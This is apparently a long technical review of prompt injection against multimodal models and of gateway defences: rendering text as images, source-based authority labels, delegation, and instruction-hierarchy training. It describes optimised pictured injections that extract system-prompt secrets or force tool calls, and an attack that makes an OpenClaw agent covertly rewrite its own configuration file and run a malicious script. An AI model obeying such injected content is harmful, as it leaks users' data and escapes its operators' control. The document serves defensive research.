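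The researchers also compared the rendering defence with three programs that detect or remove injections, using three new attack texts on three models. At least one text worked in 3.6% of cases with rendering, in 12.5% to 32.1% with DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove injections, and in more than half with the other two programs. The researchers did not adapt the attacks to any of the four defences, so the ranking might change if attackers did.

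### What rendering costs

Rendering hardly affected tasks that only required understanding. On a customer-service test with long conversations, three models lost between 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points. Rendering had a larger effect on code editing for two models. The share of software issues fixed fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but stayed at 65% for Kimi-K2.6.

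The cause was that the model has to quote a line exactly before changing it, and one wrong character makes the edit fail. The share of Claude Haiku 4.5's edits that failed because the quoted text wasn't in the file rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. The model's overall success fell much less because it could try again.

Models also miscopied long numbers. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to transcribe pages from AgentDojo, it got 99.4% of all words right, but only 92.7% of those containing digits or parts of web and email addresses. It typically dropped a zero or repeated digits in an account number. Such errors can make an attack fail by accident, for example when a model tries to send money to the attacker but gets the account wrong. However, they explain only a small part of the protection, since counting failed attempts as successes raised the attack success rate for images by at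 most 6.2 percentage points.

Long documents rendered as pictures need to be split into separate pages, because a single tall picture can exceed a service's size limit or become unreadable when the service shrinks it. On seven office tasks with long tool results, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 90% with text, 14% with one tall picture and 99% with separate pages. Rendering also raised the total cost of a task by about 26% to 55%, because services charge more for a picture than for the words in it.

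### Speech, and where the preference comes from

The same defence works with sound. Zhang and colleagues converted the documents into synthetic speech and gave the model the recording without a transcript. On GPT-Audio Mini, attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time as text but only 1.3% as speech. On Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rates were 50.5% for text and 15.8% for speech. However, GPT-Audio Mini's accuracy on the user's questions under attack fell from 100% with text to 91.3% with speech. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, since speech is slow and expensive to produce, but the results suggest that the effect isn't specific to vision.

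Their explanation is that developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with typed examples, while images and recordings appear in training mainly as things to describe or transcribe. To test this, they compared four open models before and after instruction tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to follow instructions.

| Model | Attack success as text, before → after tuning | Attack success as image, before → after tuning |
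|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% → 26.2% | 0% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% → 69.0% | 0% → 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% → 90.5% | 0% → 0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% → 57.1% | 2.4% → 4.8% |

Tuning raised obedience to text more than obedience to images in all four models. But InternVL3.5-38B already had a gap of nearly 48 points before tuning, so tuning can't fully explain it. The two versions of each model also differ in everything else their developers did after the first stage of training.

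In a second experiment, the researchers trained three open models to answer 12,379 harmless instructions rendered as images. The training data contained no attacks, yet the success rate of injections presented as images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on all three models. The researchers did not train comparison models on the same instructions as text, so part of the rise may come from additional training in following instructions generally.

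The protection is therefore a side effect of current training, and any update could weaken it. Agents that operate a computer through screenshots are a concern because their developers have good reason to train them to act on what appears on screen.

### Reading a command without following it

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested which commands still work when they appear in images. They asked six models questions based on 191 sources and inserted commands to add a marker after the answer, put the answer in a special format or replace it with a fixed phrase. The table shows results for three of the models, again with text first and images second.

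| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% → 5% | 72% → 11% | 99% → 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% → 0% | 72% → 0% | 30% → 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% → 47% | 98% → 60% | 31% → 0.2% |

Qwen resisted most commands in images that told it to add a marker, but usually obeyed the command to replace its answer. Gemini did the opposite. Averaging results across different commands can therefore hide a serious weakness.

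When Liu and colleagues let an attacker try up to eight wordings of the marker command, Qwen's gap between text and images shrank from 37 points to 3. GPT-5-nano kept a clear gap for every kind of command. Larger type and sharper type each made Qwen follow the replacement command more often, by over 25 points. The coarsest setting also made Qwen's ordinary answers worse, which is a drawback of using small, coarse type as a defence.

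Gemini correctly copied out a pictured marker command in 91% of cases when asked to, but followed the command in only 38%, so poor reading doesn't explain most of the failed attacks. The user's permission also made a large difference. The researchers changed only whether the typed prompt allowed the model to follow instructions in the source, and with permission Gemini followed every pictured command to add a marker or change the format. The typed line in *FigStep* works the same way, because it extends the user's authority to the picture.

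An experiment on Qwen's internals found that it also stores typed and pictured commands differently. Blocking the rest of the model from using the tokens of a typed marker command cut the command's success rate from 91% to 0%. Blocking the image tokens where a pictured command appeared cut the rate only from 53% to 47%, because the vision encoder had already spread the command to tokens for other parts of the page. To remove an instruction from a picture, a gateway should therefore erase the pixels before the model encodes them.

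### Repeat-After-Me

*Repeat-After-Me* shows that pictured injections are more than a minor threat to the best models, although these results might suggest otherwise. Its attacker controls one picture and can't influence the user's question, the system prompt, the tools or the chat history. The user asks a specific question about the picture, such as what a form says, so the attacker has to compete with a real task. The attacker can't see inside the model but can send it trial pictures and read the answers.

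The attack counted as a success only if the model revealed a particular private fact from its system prompt or called a particular tool with exactly the right arguments. The attack uses a visible line of writing to steer how the model's answer begins, and a second model revises the wording after each round of failures.

| Model | Private fact revealed | Exact tool call | Tool call, best earlier method |
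|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% | 18% |
| Three open models | 82–100% | 85–100% | 0–24% |

Against the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, wordings that had worked before succeeded in only 6% of tool-call attempts. Revision raised the rate to 47% on both models. The search could use up to 1,600 queries per picture, which costs money and might alert a provider that monitors for it.

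An attacker can avoid some of that exposure by preparing the picture on another model. Of the attacks that made Claude Opus 4.7 call a tool, 43% also worked on GPT-5.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers moved wordings to a different picture and question, they kept about two thirds of their success, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

The researchers then simulated an OpenClaw agent connected to a public Discord channel. The attacker was an ordinary member of the channel, and the software wrapped outsiders' messages in warnings against prompt injection. The goal was to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files without posting anything that people in the channel might notice. With text alone, the attack never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after 1,600 steps of revision. With text and an image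 together, it succeeded in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This is worse than a single bad action because it targets the agent's configuration files, which the agent loads into its system prompt every time it starts. A sentence written there moves from the lowest level of authority to the highest. In the researchers' examples, the added sentence approved actions the agent would normally refuse, such as running commands from a certain address. The sentence stays in force until someone notices it, even if the attacker deletes the original messages. The researchers also carried out the attack on a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

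The jump from 0% to 90% shows that resisting every text attack someone has tried is poor evidence of safety once the same sender can add a picture. It doesn't show that pictured words have more authority than typed ones, because the researchers didn't compare the same words in both forms. The text-only attack used different wording, and the combined attack used text to pose as the agent's owner and a picture to trigger the action.

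The attack's strength may also depend on where the picture appears in the conversation. The experiments on commercial models put it in the user's message. The researchers suspect that the attack would be weaker in a tool result, because developers train models to give tool results less weight, but they didn't test this. Delivering outside pictures as tool results still takes an application little effort where the interface allows it.

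The paper also tests several defences against tool calls.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| System prompt says to treat images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| System prompt says to call only tools the user asks for | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and restoring it | 4% | 25% | 57% |
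| Adding recognised text, with detected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Adding all recognised text between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

None of the defences worked well on all three models. Resizing nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 but left most of it intact on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the instruction about tools did almost the reverse. The researchers didn't revise the pictures to get past the defences, so the figures are best read as upper limits on the protection each one gives.

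### Believing what a picture or recording contains

A model can also accept a false statement without obeying any instruction. Lee and colleagues gave 13 models passages that contradicted what the models had already learned. Each passage came either as text or as a picture of the same text. Most models followed the passage slightly more often when it was a picture, but the two LLaVA models followed it more often when it was text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the largest difference. On one set of questions, it consistently followed the passage about 53% of the time when the passage was a picture and 21% when the passage was text.

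When a passage given as text contradicted one shown as a picture, which one a model preferred often depended on their order. On the same collection, 8 of the 13 models preferred the text in one order and the picture in the other.

When sound and text conflict, models seem to favour the text. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) told models to rely on a recording and then gave them text that contradicted it. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the conflicting text 16.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% when both sources were text. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) looked at cues such as emotion, sarcasm and the speaker's identity, and found that six models followed the text in about 78% of mismatches.

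Rendering a PDF's extracted text as an image does not protect against the false claims that Liu and Ming planted, because the image contains the same text. An image could even make a false claim more convincing to some models.

### Consequences for a gateway

The main consequence for design is that copying recognised text from an image into the prompt can raise the text's authority, and rendering outside text as an image can lower it. This is an inference from these experiments, which tested models and single defences rather than complete gateways.

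Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Qwen followed only 1.1% of the commands pictured on a set of pages. When they ran text recognition on those pages and gave Qwen the resulting text instead, it followed 41.8%, despite recognition errors. In both cases, they used the system prompt to instruct Qwen to treat the source as untrusted. This result comes from one small model, and in *Repeat-After-Me* the recognised text did not cause this harm when it was placed between two warnings and accompanied by the original picture. But many applications add recognised text to the prompt for convenience, without any warning.

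A gateway should therefore send text recognised in a picture to its filters and consistency checks, and add that text to the prompt only when the task needs it. Any text it adds should keep the picture's source label and stay out of the user's own message.

Transcribing a podcast keeps signals hidden in the audio away from the language model, but it turns any openly spoken instruction into text. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-Audio Mini was about twenty times as likely to follow an injected instruction in text as in speech. The transcript of an outside recording therefore needs safeguards at least as strong as those for a web page.

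Rendering emails, web pages and other prose as images is worth considering if adaptive tests on the chosen model show a benefit. Program code, account numbers and anything else the model must copy exactly should stay as text. If the model needs an exact value from a rendered page, ordinary code can copy it from the canonical text into the tool call after the user confirms it.

Rendering text as an image could also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If a user uploads a text file containing a harmful request and types a harmless line asking the model to complete it, a gateway that renders the file creates the same kind of input that Gong and colleagues used for their jailbreak. The filter for harmful requests should therefore run on the file's text together with the typed prompt before the gateway renders the file.

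## Tying authority to the source of an input

Models follow instructions to different degrees depending on whether they are typed, spoken or shown in an image, and these differences have little to do with who wrote the instructions. The gateway therefore has to determine each item's authority from its source and record it in the source label. Converted items, such as transcripts and recognised text, are the hardest to label because the gateway's own software produces them and they look like any other string.

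### The rule for converted items

Give each party a number: 0 for outsiders and unknown senders, 1 for the user, 2 for the developer and 3 for the model's provider. The authority *A*(*x*) of an original item *x* is the number of the lowest-ranked party that could have written any of its content. When a conversion *f* produces a new item from the items *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the new item's authority must satisfy

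*A*(*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)) ≤ min(*A*(*x*₁), …, *A*(*x*ₙ))

Here *f* can be text recognition, transcription, captioning, translation or summarising. The inequality applies at every step, so a stranger's letter still has authority 0 after it has been through text recognition, translation and summarising. The inequality also lets the gateway lower an item's authority, for instance after a consistency check raises an alarm, and no later conversion can restore it. Computer security has long used the same idea, called the "low-water mark", to protect data integrity.

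Whoever converts an input can also count as a contributor to it. An outside company that transcribes the user's speech could change the words, so the transcript keeps the user's authority only if the developer trusts that company at least as much as it trusts the user.

The minimum applies only to items that a conversion merges. If a request contains a typed question and a stranger's document, each keeps its own label. Otherwise the user's question would lose its authority whenever the request included a web page. But the page contributes to whatever the model writes after reading it, so the minimum applies to that text too. OpenAI's Model Spec is consistent with this, because it gives no authority to the assistant's earlier messages.

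An item at 0 can still supply facts. The number only settles whose instructions count, and a document without authority may be perfectly accurate.

### A spoken request and a photographed letter

Suppose a user photographs a letter from a landlord and says into the phone, "Put this appointment in my calendar." The letter contains the date of an inspection and an instruction to confirm by emailing a copy of the reader's passport.

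| Item | Contributors | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the request | User | 1 |
| Transcript of the request | User | 1 |
| Photograph of the letter | User and landlord | 0 |
| Text recognised in the photograph | User and landlord | 0 |
| Translation of that text | User and landlord | 0 |
| One summary of the request and the letter | User and landlord | 0 |

The transcript has the user's authority, so it can justify a calendar entry, and the date comes from the recognised text. The request for the passport appears only in the letter, so the assistant should mention it and leave the decision to the user.

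An application can assign the wrong authority to an input even without a clever attack. If it pastes the recognised text into the user's message beneath the transcript, both strings carry the user role, and the authority of the landlord's sentence rises from 0 to 1.

A television in the background would add another contributor to the recording. If the rule applied to the whole recording, the user would lose all authority, so the gateway should label each speaker's words separately where it can.

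### Why simpler rules fail

A rule that images never carry authority is easy to enforce but too strict. Someone who photographs a handwritten shopping list and says "Order everything on this list" wants the assistant to act on the writing in the picture.

The wording of OpenAI's Model Spec shows the difficulty of using modality as a stand-in for source. The spec gives "multimodal data" no authority by default, and OpenAI's definition of a message names images and audio as examples of such data. Taken literally, this would give a spoken request to a voice assistant no authority until the user typed a sentence granting it some. OpenAI sells voice assistants, so it can't intend this. A rule based on source avoids the problem by giving speech from the user's own microphone, in the user's own turn, the user's authority by default.

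The opposite rule, that attachments carry the user's authority, is too permissive. People often attach a document precisely because someone else wrote it. Under that rule, the recruiter's software would treat the hidden line in the CV as an instruction from the recruiter.

### Delegation

Delegation means that a party lends an item some of its own authority for a stated purpose. The photographed shopping list starts at 0, because the gateway can't tell who wrote it. The user's spoken sentence then lets the list decide which groceries to order. If a party *g* grants item *y* authority over a set of actions *D*, an instruction *i* in that item has the effective authority

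*E*(*i*) = *a*(*g*) if *i* falls within *D*, and *A*(*y*) otherwise

where *a*(*g*) is the number of the party that made the grant. *D* can contain only actions that *g* could have ordered directly.

The gateway should store the grant separately from the item's own authority. When it runs text recognition on the list, the grant also covers the recognised words, because they are the same list in another form, and the conversion doesn't raise their own authority. If someone has added "and send £500 to this account" at the bottom, that line falls outside *D* and its authority stays at 0.

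A developer can give quoted text partial authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer quotes a customer's communication preferences and tells the model to use them for style but to ignore anything that affects the substance of its behaviour. The preferences include a closing thank-you and any shipping discount the customer wants. The customer then asks for free shipping. The model should refuse the free shipping and end with the thank-you. OpenAI also marks an answer without the thank-you as a violation, so the model can't ignore the quoted text entirely.

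An attacker can also change a source after the user has given it authority. In another example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, and an attacker then edits the page to include directives to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The user did delegate to that page but presumably didn't expect those steps, so the assistant should stop and ask.

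Users don't always say explicitly which inputs the model should follow. A developer who asks a coding agent for a new feature expects it to follow the project's README and AGENTS files (notes that tell people and agents how to work on the code) without being told to. OpenAI calls this implicit delegation and asks the model to judge it from the context. An AGENTS file in the current folder deserves more trust than a random text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. The model should ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about those that may be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer.

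This is reasonable guidance for a model, but an attacker who can write in the README can exploit it by arguing persuasively that the user would want a certain step. A gateway can limit the damage by accepting implicit delegation only for actions inside a sandbox and requiring an explicit grant for anything that sends data out, spends money or changes permissions. Some actions that seem to involve only reading also need an explicit grant. In OpenAI's example of a tax question, a web page recommends checking eligibility at a URL that contains the user's social security number and income. Opening that URL would send both to the site.

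Several limits keep a grant from reaching further than the user meant:

- It should apply to the exact version of the item that the gateway checked, since a web page can change after the user last read it.
- It should not pass onwards. If the README says to follow the instructions on some other site, that site needs its own grant.
- It should end with the task.
- It should cover named tools and a maximum cost.

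For the last two, the Model Spec suggests putting an agent's agreed limits in a structured record with fields for the allowed tools, the deadline, the maximum cost and any constraints on particular tools. Any helper agents must work within the same limits. In its example of a trip to London, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for completing the bookings, then waits for the user's approval before starting.

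### OpenAI's clause and its history

OpenAI's clause on multimodal data, file attachments and tool outputs also covers quoted text in any message, including a developer's. Quoted text includes text in quotation marks, in a structured format such as JSON or XML, or in special blocks for untrusted content. For example, a developer might quote a blog comment and ask whether it is spam. If the commenter assures language models that it isn't, that assurance has no authority, even though it appears in a developer message.

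The list of untrusted content has changed little since OpenAI's first draft in May 2024. Most of the changes concern delegation. The draft allowed "explicit instructions provided in unquoted text" to override the default. By April 2025, OpenAI had a separate "No Authority" level at the bottom of the ranking, and the model was to ignore content at that level unless a higher-level instruction "explicitly" delegated authority to it. By 27 October 2025, OpenAI had removed "explicitly" from that sentence and recognised implicit delegation to tool outputs.

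OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the October change as a clarification that models may treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The notes also say that in September 2025 OpenAI renamed its top level of authority from Platform to Root and placed it above system messages, which had ranked equally with it. OpenAI updated the document again in December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. The notes for those versions mention no change to the clause on tool outputs, but both versions include minor edits that the notes don't list.

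The October change suits coding agents, which would be tedious to use if users had to give written permission for every README. But it also makes the decision depend less on the user's words and more on the model's interpretation of the situation, which attackers try to distort through prompt injection.

Rules can also limit actions regardless of who requests them. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, cites the rule that Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions, which comes from Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's published account of intended behaviour. The rule depends on an action's consequences, so it still applies when a label is wrong or a user has delegated carelessly. OpenAI has similar guidance on side effects. For example, an assistant asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them so that the user can get them back. Such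 rules complement source labels but can't replace them, because many injected instructions lead to small, reversible actions that the user still didn't want.

### How labels travel

A source label is safest in a record in the gateway's own storage. Each item's record holds its identifier, source, channel and authority, the items it came from, the conversion that produced it, and any grants. Only ordinary code writes these fields.

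The model receives only a rough copy of this record because its interface has few places to put it. A message role applies to a whole message, so a typed question and a photograph in the same message share the user role. OpenAI's definition of a message allows the content to be divided into separate pieces of text, untrusted text, images or audio, and each piece should have its own label.

OpenAI advises developers to use untrusted-text blocks "when available", but the Model Spec doesn't explain how to create one. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec describes behaviour and avoids details such as token formats, which may change. In the forum thread *Regarding the "untrusted_text blocks" Described in the Model Spec*, a developer typed the label into the prompt as a code block's heading. This seemed to work, since the model treated the text inside as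 data. Another member pointed out that the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was older than the feature. It had probably reacted to the layout or to the request for a summary, so one successful trial is poor evidence that a model recognises a label.

If there is no such block, OpenAI recommends putting the quoted passage in JSON, XML or YAML. JSON and XML require the application to escape certain characters, so a sender can't end the passage early by typing a closing mark. Using a new random string as the delimiter for each request has a similar effect, because the sender can't guess it. Both methods preserve the boundary only for a program that parses the prompt, because language models also use the style of a text to judge where it came from.

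Pasted text has no boundary separating it from what the user typed. OpenAI wants the model to infer where the pasted part begins and treat it as if the user had quoted it. An application can often do better, because its input box registers a paste as a separate event. It could mark the pasted text as of unknown origin and leave the typed text at the user's level of authority.

A cache can cause a gateway to give an input the wrong authority. To save time, a gateway may store the text it recognised in a picture and reuse it when the same picture arrives again. Suppose a developer uploads a picture of the company's instructions, and a stranger later emails the same file. If the cache stores the authority along with the text, the stranger's copy gets the developer's authority. The cache should therefore store only the content, and the gateway should label each input according to its source every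 time it arrives.

**Memory** loses labels over a longer period. Suppose an agent reads an email saying that invoices now go to a new address, and saves this as a user preference. In the next session, the application loads the agent's notes into the system prompt, which gives a stranger's sentence nearly the highest authority available. The attack on OpenClaw's configuration files worked similarly. OpenAI says the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and lists memory among the product's other features, so the application has to keep the label. The application should give each note the authority of its least authoritative source and load it as data.

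**Summaries and truncation** can separate a grant of authority from its limits. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software drops part of it and prioritises the newest and most relevant information. In the shop example, it could keep the customer's preferences but drop the sentence that restricted them to style. If the whole conversation is summarised instead, the rule gives the summary an authority of 0 because strangers contributed to it, so the user's earlier instructions lose their force. If the application labels the summary as the user's, the strangers' text gets the user's authority. It is better to keep the user's and developer's instructions word for word, with their labels, and summarise only the outside content.

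The tool role doesn't distinguish between sources. A search of the user's mailbox returns strangers' emails and the user's own drafts, all under that role. This is the safer kind of error, because it gives the drafts no more authority than the emails. But when one agent gives work to another, untrusted text can gain authority. If the main agent copies part of a web page into the task description, the helper agent may receive it as a user message. To prevent this, each passage of the task needs a label giving its source, and the software connecting the agents needs a field for that label.

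### Do models respect the ranking?

A correct label helps only as far as the model acts on it. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, Yeo and Kim (2026) tested whether models that accept images gave the system message priority over the user. Their benchmark, VSysBench, starts from 517 pairs of a picture and a question. GPT-5.1 wrote rules for the system message, such as adopting a persona only if the picture contains a person, or listing the coordinates of objects before answering. After automatic filtering and a check by a human reviewer, 2,258 combinations of pairs and rules remained. Each has a second version in which the user tells the model to disregard the rule, which brings the total to 4,516 test cases.

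GPT-5-Mini judged the answers of 16 models. The table shows how often eight of them followed the system message.

| Model | User's message compatible | User contradicts the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 67.0% | 59.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.4% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34.8% | 19.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 52.3% | 15.7% |
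| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.9% | 8.4% |

Yeo and Kim conclude that the way a developer trains a model matters more than its size. In the Qwen family, the largest model gave way to the user most often, perhaps because it was better at following users' instructions. In the GPT-5.4 family, the larger models gave way less often, and the share of cases in which they held out rose from 59.5% for Nano to 67.8% for Mini and 83.3% for the full model. Developers seem able to train models to follow the ranking.

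The benchmark's rules made answers less accurate even when nothing contradicted them. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the underlying questions fell from 83.1% with a default system prompt to 52.4% with one of the rules, and GPT-5.4's fell from 75.7% to 48.4%. Many of the rules require unusual formats, so a short instruction about which sources to trust may reduce accuracy much less, but these results are still a reason to measure accuracy after adding one.

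Almost all the models had the most trouble with rules that depended on the content of the picture. The joint score used here credits a correct answer only if it also follows the rule. Qwen3-VL-32B's score on these picture-dependent rules fell from 22.2% to 1.4% when the user objected. GPT-5.4 scored 40.0% on them, barely below its 40.9% over all rules without a conflict, so the difficulty is much smaller for the best models.

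In VSysBench, the user types the text that contradicts the system message. The benchmark therefore tests whether models rank the system message above the user. It does not test whether they give a stranger's words in an image the lower authority indicated by their label.

### Training on conflicts between instructions

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to rank instructions by source. In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) tested whether this training carries over from text to images. They started with 7,192 text examples, each with a system message that sets a simple rule, such as answering in exactly three paragraphs. The user's request fits the rule in half the examples and conflicts with it in the other half. A program checks each answer and rewards the model for following the system message when the two conflict and for doing what the user asked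 when they don't.

They made a second training set of the same size by turning every user request into an image of black text. A third set took half its examples from each of the first two. They trained two small open models, the 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, and added a system prompt that explained the ranking. None of the examples involved harmful requests.

In the *FigStep* attack, the picture shows the harmful request openly. In the word-replacement attack, harmless words replace the harmful ones in the picture, and the typed text explains how to swap them back. In the mirrored attack, the writing in the picture runs backwards. The last column counts only cases where the model restored the sentence.

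| Model and training | FigStep | Word replacement | Mirrored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 28.0% | 29.0% | 11.2% |
| 4B, prompt only | 13.8% | 27.0% | 21.6% |
| 4B, text | 9.8% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| 4B, images | 8.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| 4B, mixed | 0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 8B, untrained | 4.2% | 13.2% | 24.3% |
| 8B, prompt only | 0% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| 8B, text | 0% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
| 8B, images | 0% | 4.2% | 19.3% |
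| 8B, mixed | 0% | 4.4% | 15.3% |

Training on text alone helped against the first two attacks, so some of what the models learned carries over to pictures. On mirrored text, however, it raised the attack's success rate against the smaller model from 11.2% to 29.2%. Improvement in reading mirrored text can't explain much of this rise, since every version of the smaller model restored at least 96% of the sentences. The rise disappeared when the training included images.

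On the larger model, all three kinds of training did worse against mirrored text than the prompt alone. Reading ability matters here, because the model with only the prompt failed to restore 22.8% of the sentences, while the trained versions failed on 3% to 5%. But the trained versions also did worse over the complete test, which counts unread sentences as harmless. Attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time with the prompt alone and 14.6% to 18.6% of the time after training. Sansoterra and colleagues also report a combined score that ranks mixed training first, but it penalises a failure to read the request as heavily as a harmful answer. An operator who mainly wants to avoid harmful answers would prefer the untrained model with the prompt, at least until a model that reads better replaces it.

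Smaller differences in the table deserve little weight, since the untrained 8B model's figure for word replacement was 13.2% in the main test but between 29% and 31% in three later runs. On that attack, the three kinds of training did not differ significantly for the larger model, but mixed training was significantly better than text training for the smaller one. The automated judge was also lenient, passing 12 of 43 answers that human reviewers considered unsafe. The attack success rate counts only answers with the worst of five scores. If answers with the second-worst score are also counted, word replacement succeeded on the larger model 52.8% of the time with the prompt alone and 24.4% after mixed training.

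A further test on the smaller model showed that conflicts in the training data matter. When the researchers trained it only on pictured requests that fitted the system message, the model practiced reading instructions in pictures but did not learn when to disregard them. Word replacement still succeeded 22.6% of the time, and the mirrored attack 24.2%.

The training had drawbacks, which were largest when it used text alone. The larger model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82.6% to 76.0% after text-only training and to 79.1% after mixed training. In a separate test with typed jailbreaks, the share of harmless requests it completed fell from 96.0% to 77.6% after text-only training and to 87.2% after mixed training. Mixed training also reduced harmful actions by web agents from 26.0% to 18.0% with no loss on harmless tasks, although the agents completed only 24% of those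 before the training.

In all of these tests the attacker is the user. The system prompt applies the loose rule again, telling the models to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input. That is adequate for jailbreaks, because users can't get more from the model by putting a request in an image than by typing it. But it is wrong for a photographed letter, whose text may come from someone else. Half of the image examples reward the model for following instructions in the picture. Zhang and colleagues found that training on harmless instructions in images made three other models more likely to obey injections in images. Sansoterra and colleagues did not test for this effect.

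To teach the rule for converted items, training would have to vary the source label while keeping the picture the same. The model would be rewarded for following the writing in the picture when the label marks it as the user's own note, and for answering the user's question about it when the label marks it as a stranger's letter. Other examples would include a grant of authority that covers only some of the letter's instructions. The text recognised in each picture should also appear as plain text under the same labels, so that the model can't learn to rely on whether the input is an image or text.

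ARGUS, a defence from December 2025, steers the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, without retraining the model. Steering requires access to those activations, so an operator can add it to an open model but not to a commercial service. Neither retraining nor steering guarantees that the model will follow a label. Sansoterra and colleagues found cases in which the model's written reasoning correctly identified the conflict with the system message, but the final answer still gave the harmful help. Code outside the model therefore also has to check the label before a tool call goes ahead.

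## What input checks cannot guarantee

A gateway can do everything described so far and still deliver a malicious instruction. For example, if the landlord's request for a copy of the tenant's passport is in plain type, it is already in canonical form and every reading of it gives the same text. Some landlords do ask for identity documents, so the wording doesn't show whether the request is honest.

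### Why language has no parameterised query

Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by sending the command and the typed values separately. This works because the database engine can determine the command's structure, such as which table to search, without the values.

A language model doesn't first fix the structure of its task and then treat the rest of its input as data. An application can put the letter in a separate field, but the model still predicts its answer from all of its input at once. The user needs the letter to affect the answer for the summary to be useful, and the same computation produces both that effect and any unwanted ones.

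Escaping doesn't carry over to language models either. Only a few characters have special meaning in a database command, and a program can neutralise all of them, but any English sentence can work as an instruction in the right context. David C therefore warns against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. Brauchler goes further in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk from the security company NCC Group, and says that nobody can sanitise natural language, because safe and dangerous inputs overlap.

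### The forgeability theorem

Bhattarai and Vu try to turn this into a formal result. They begin by defining command–data separation. A system has it if a trusted part of the system, outside the attacker's control, assigns every input *x* to one of two classes,

prov(*x*) ∈ {command, data}

and meets these conditions:

- **Unforgeability:** the class depends on an authenticated channel or a fixed property of the representation, never on a judgement about what the text means.
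- **Verifiability before execution:** the system can check the class before it acts, and nothing the attacker sends can change it.
- **Non-bypass:** no input in the data class can trigger an operation reserved for commands.

The theorem applies when the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted content in one stream of tokens, and the system decides which parts are commands using only the content and the model's own computation. Under these conditions, an attacker can forge any separator that the system has merely learned. Some text exists that will, "with non-zero probability", make the model treat an untrusted passage as a trusted instruction. The theorem also covers a second model that screens the same stream.

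Bhattarai and Vu conclude that any learned boundary can be forged, because the attacker and the classifier work in the same space of texts, though they only sketch the proof. A separator that works from content relies on a rule of thumb about tokens, some of which the attacker chooses. The attacker can imitate role markers, copy the style of a system prompt or search for strings that cross the learned boundary.

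The theorem depends mostly on its second premise. It no longer applies if the gateway keeps a verified source label outside the stream and ordinary code acts on that label, even though the model still reads everything in one sequence.

The sketch also comes close to assuming its conclusion, because its main step is that content-based rules are "forgeable by construction". A stricter argument is that a classifier that receives only text must give identical texts the same verdict, so it can't distinguish a user from a stranger who produces exactly the same input. But a stranger usually controls only part of the sequence. If the application stops outsiders from producing the reserved marker tokens, the two inputs are never identical, and a simple parser could tell them apart perfectly. Trained models don't behave like that parser because they also rely on style and position, but researchers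 discovered this by experiment, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

"Non-zero probability" is a weak claim too. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability above zero, so nearly any answer can follow nearly any input, with or without an attacker. What matters is the size of the probability. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

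1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is about 63%. If *p* is one in a billion, that chance falls to about one in a million. Cryptographic systems also have a non-zero chance of being broken, because anyone might guess a key, but their designers can calculate how small that chance is. Nobody can calculate such a bound for a trained model's resistance to injection, which is the best reason to take the theorem seriously.

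Bhattarai and Vu accept much of this. They say the theorem doesn't mean that attackers will compromise every deployment or that defences never help in practice. Their claim is about guarantees, and they consider a 5% attack success rate unacceptable when one success can leak a password. That seems right for an agent that holds passwords.

### What adaptive testing found

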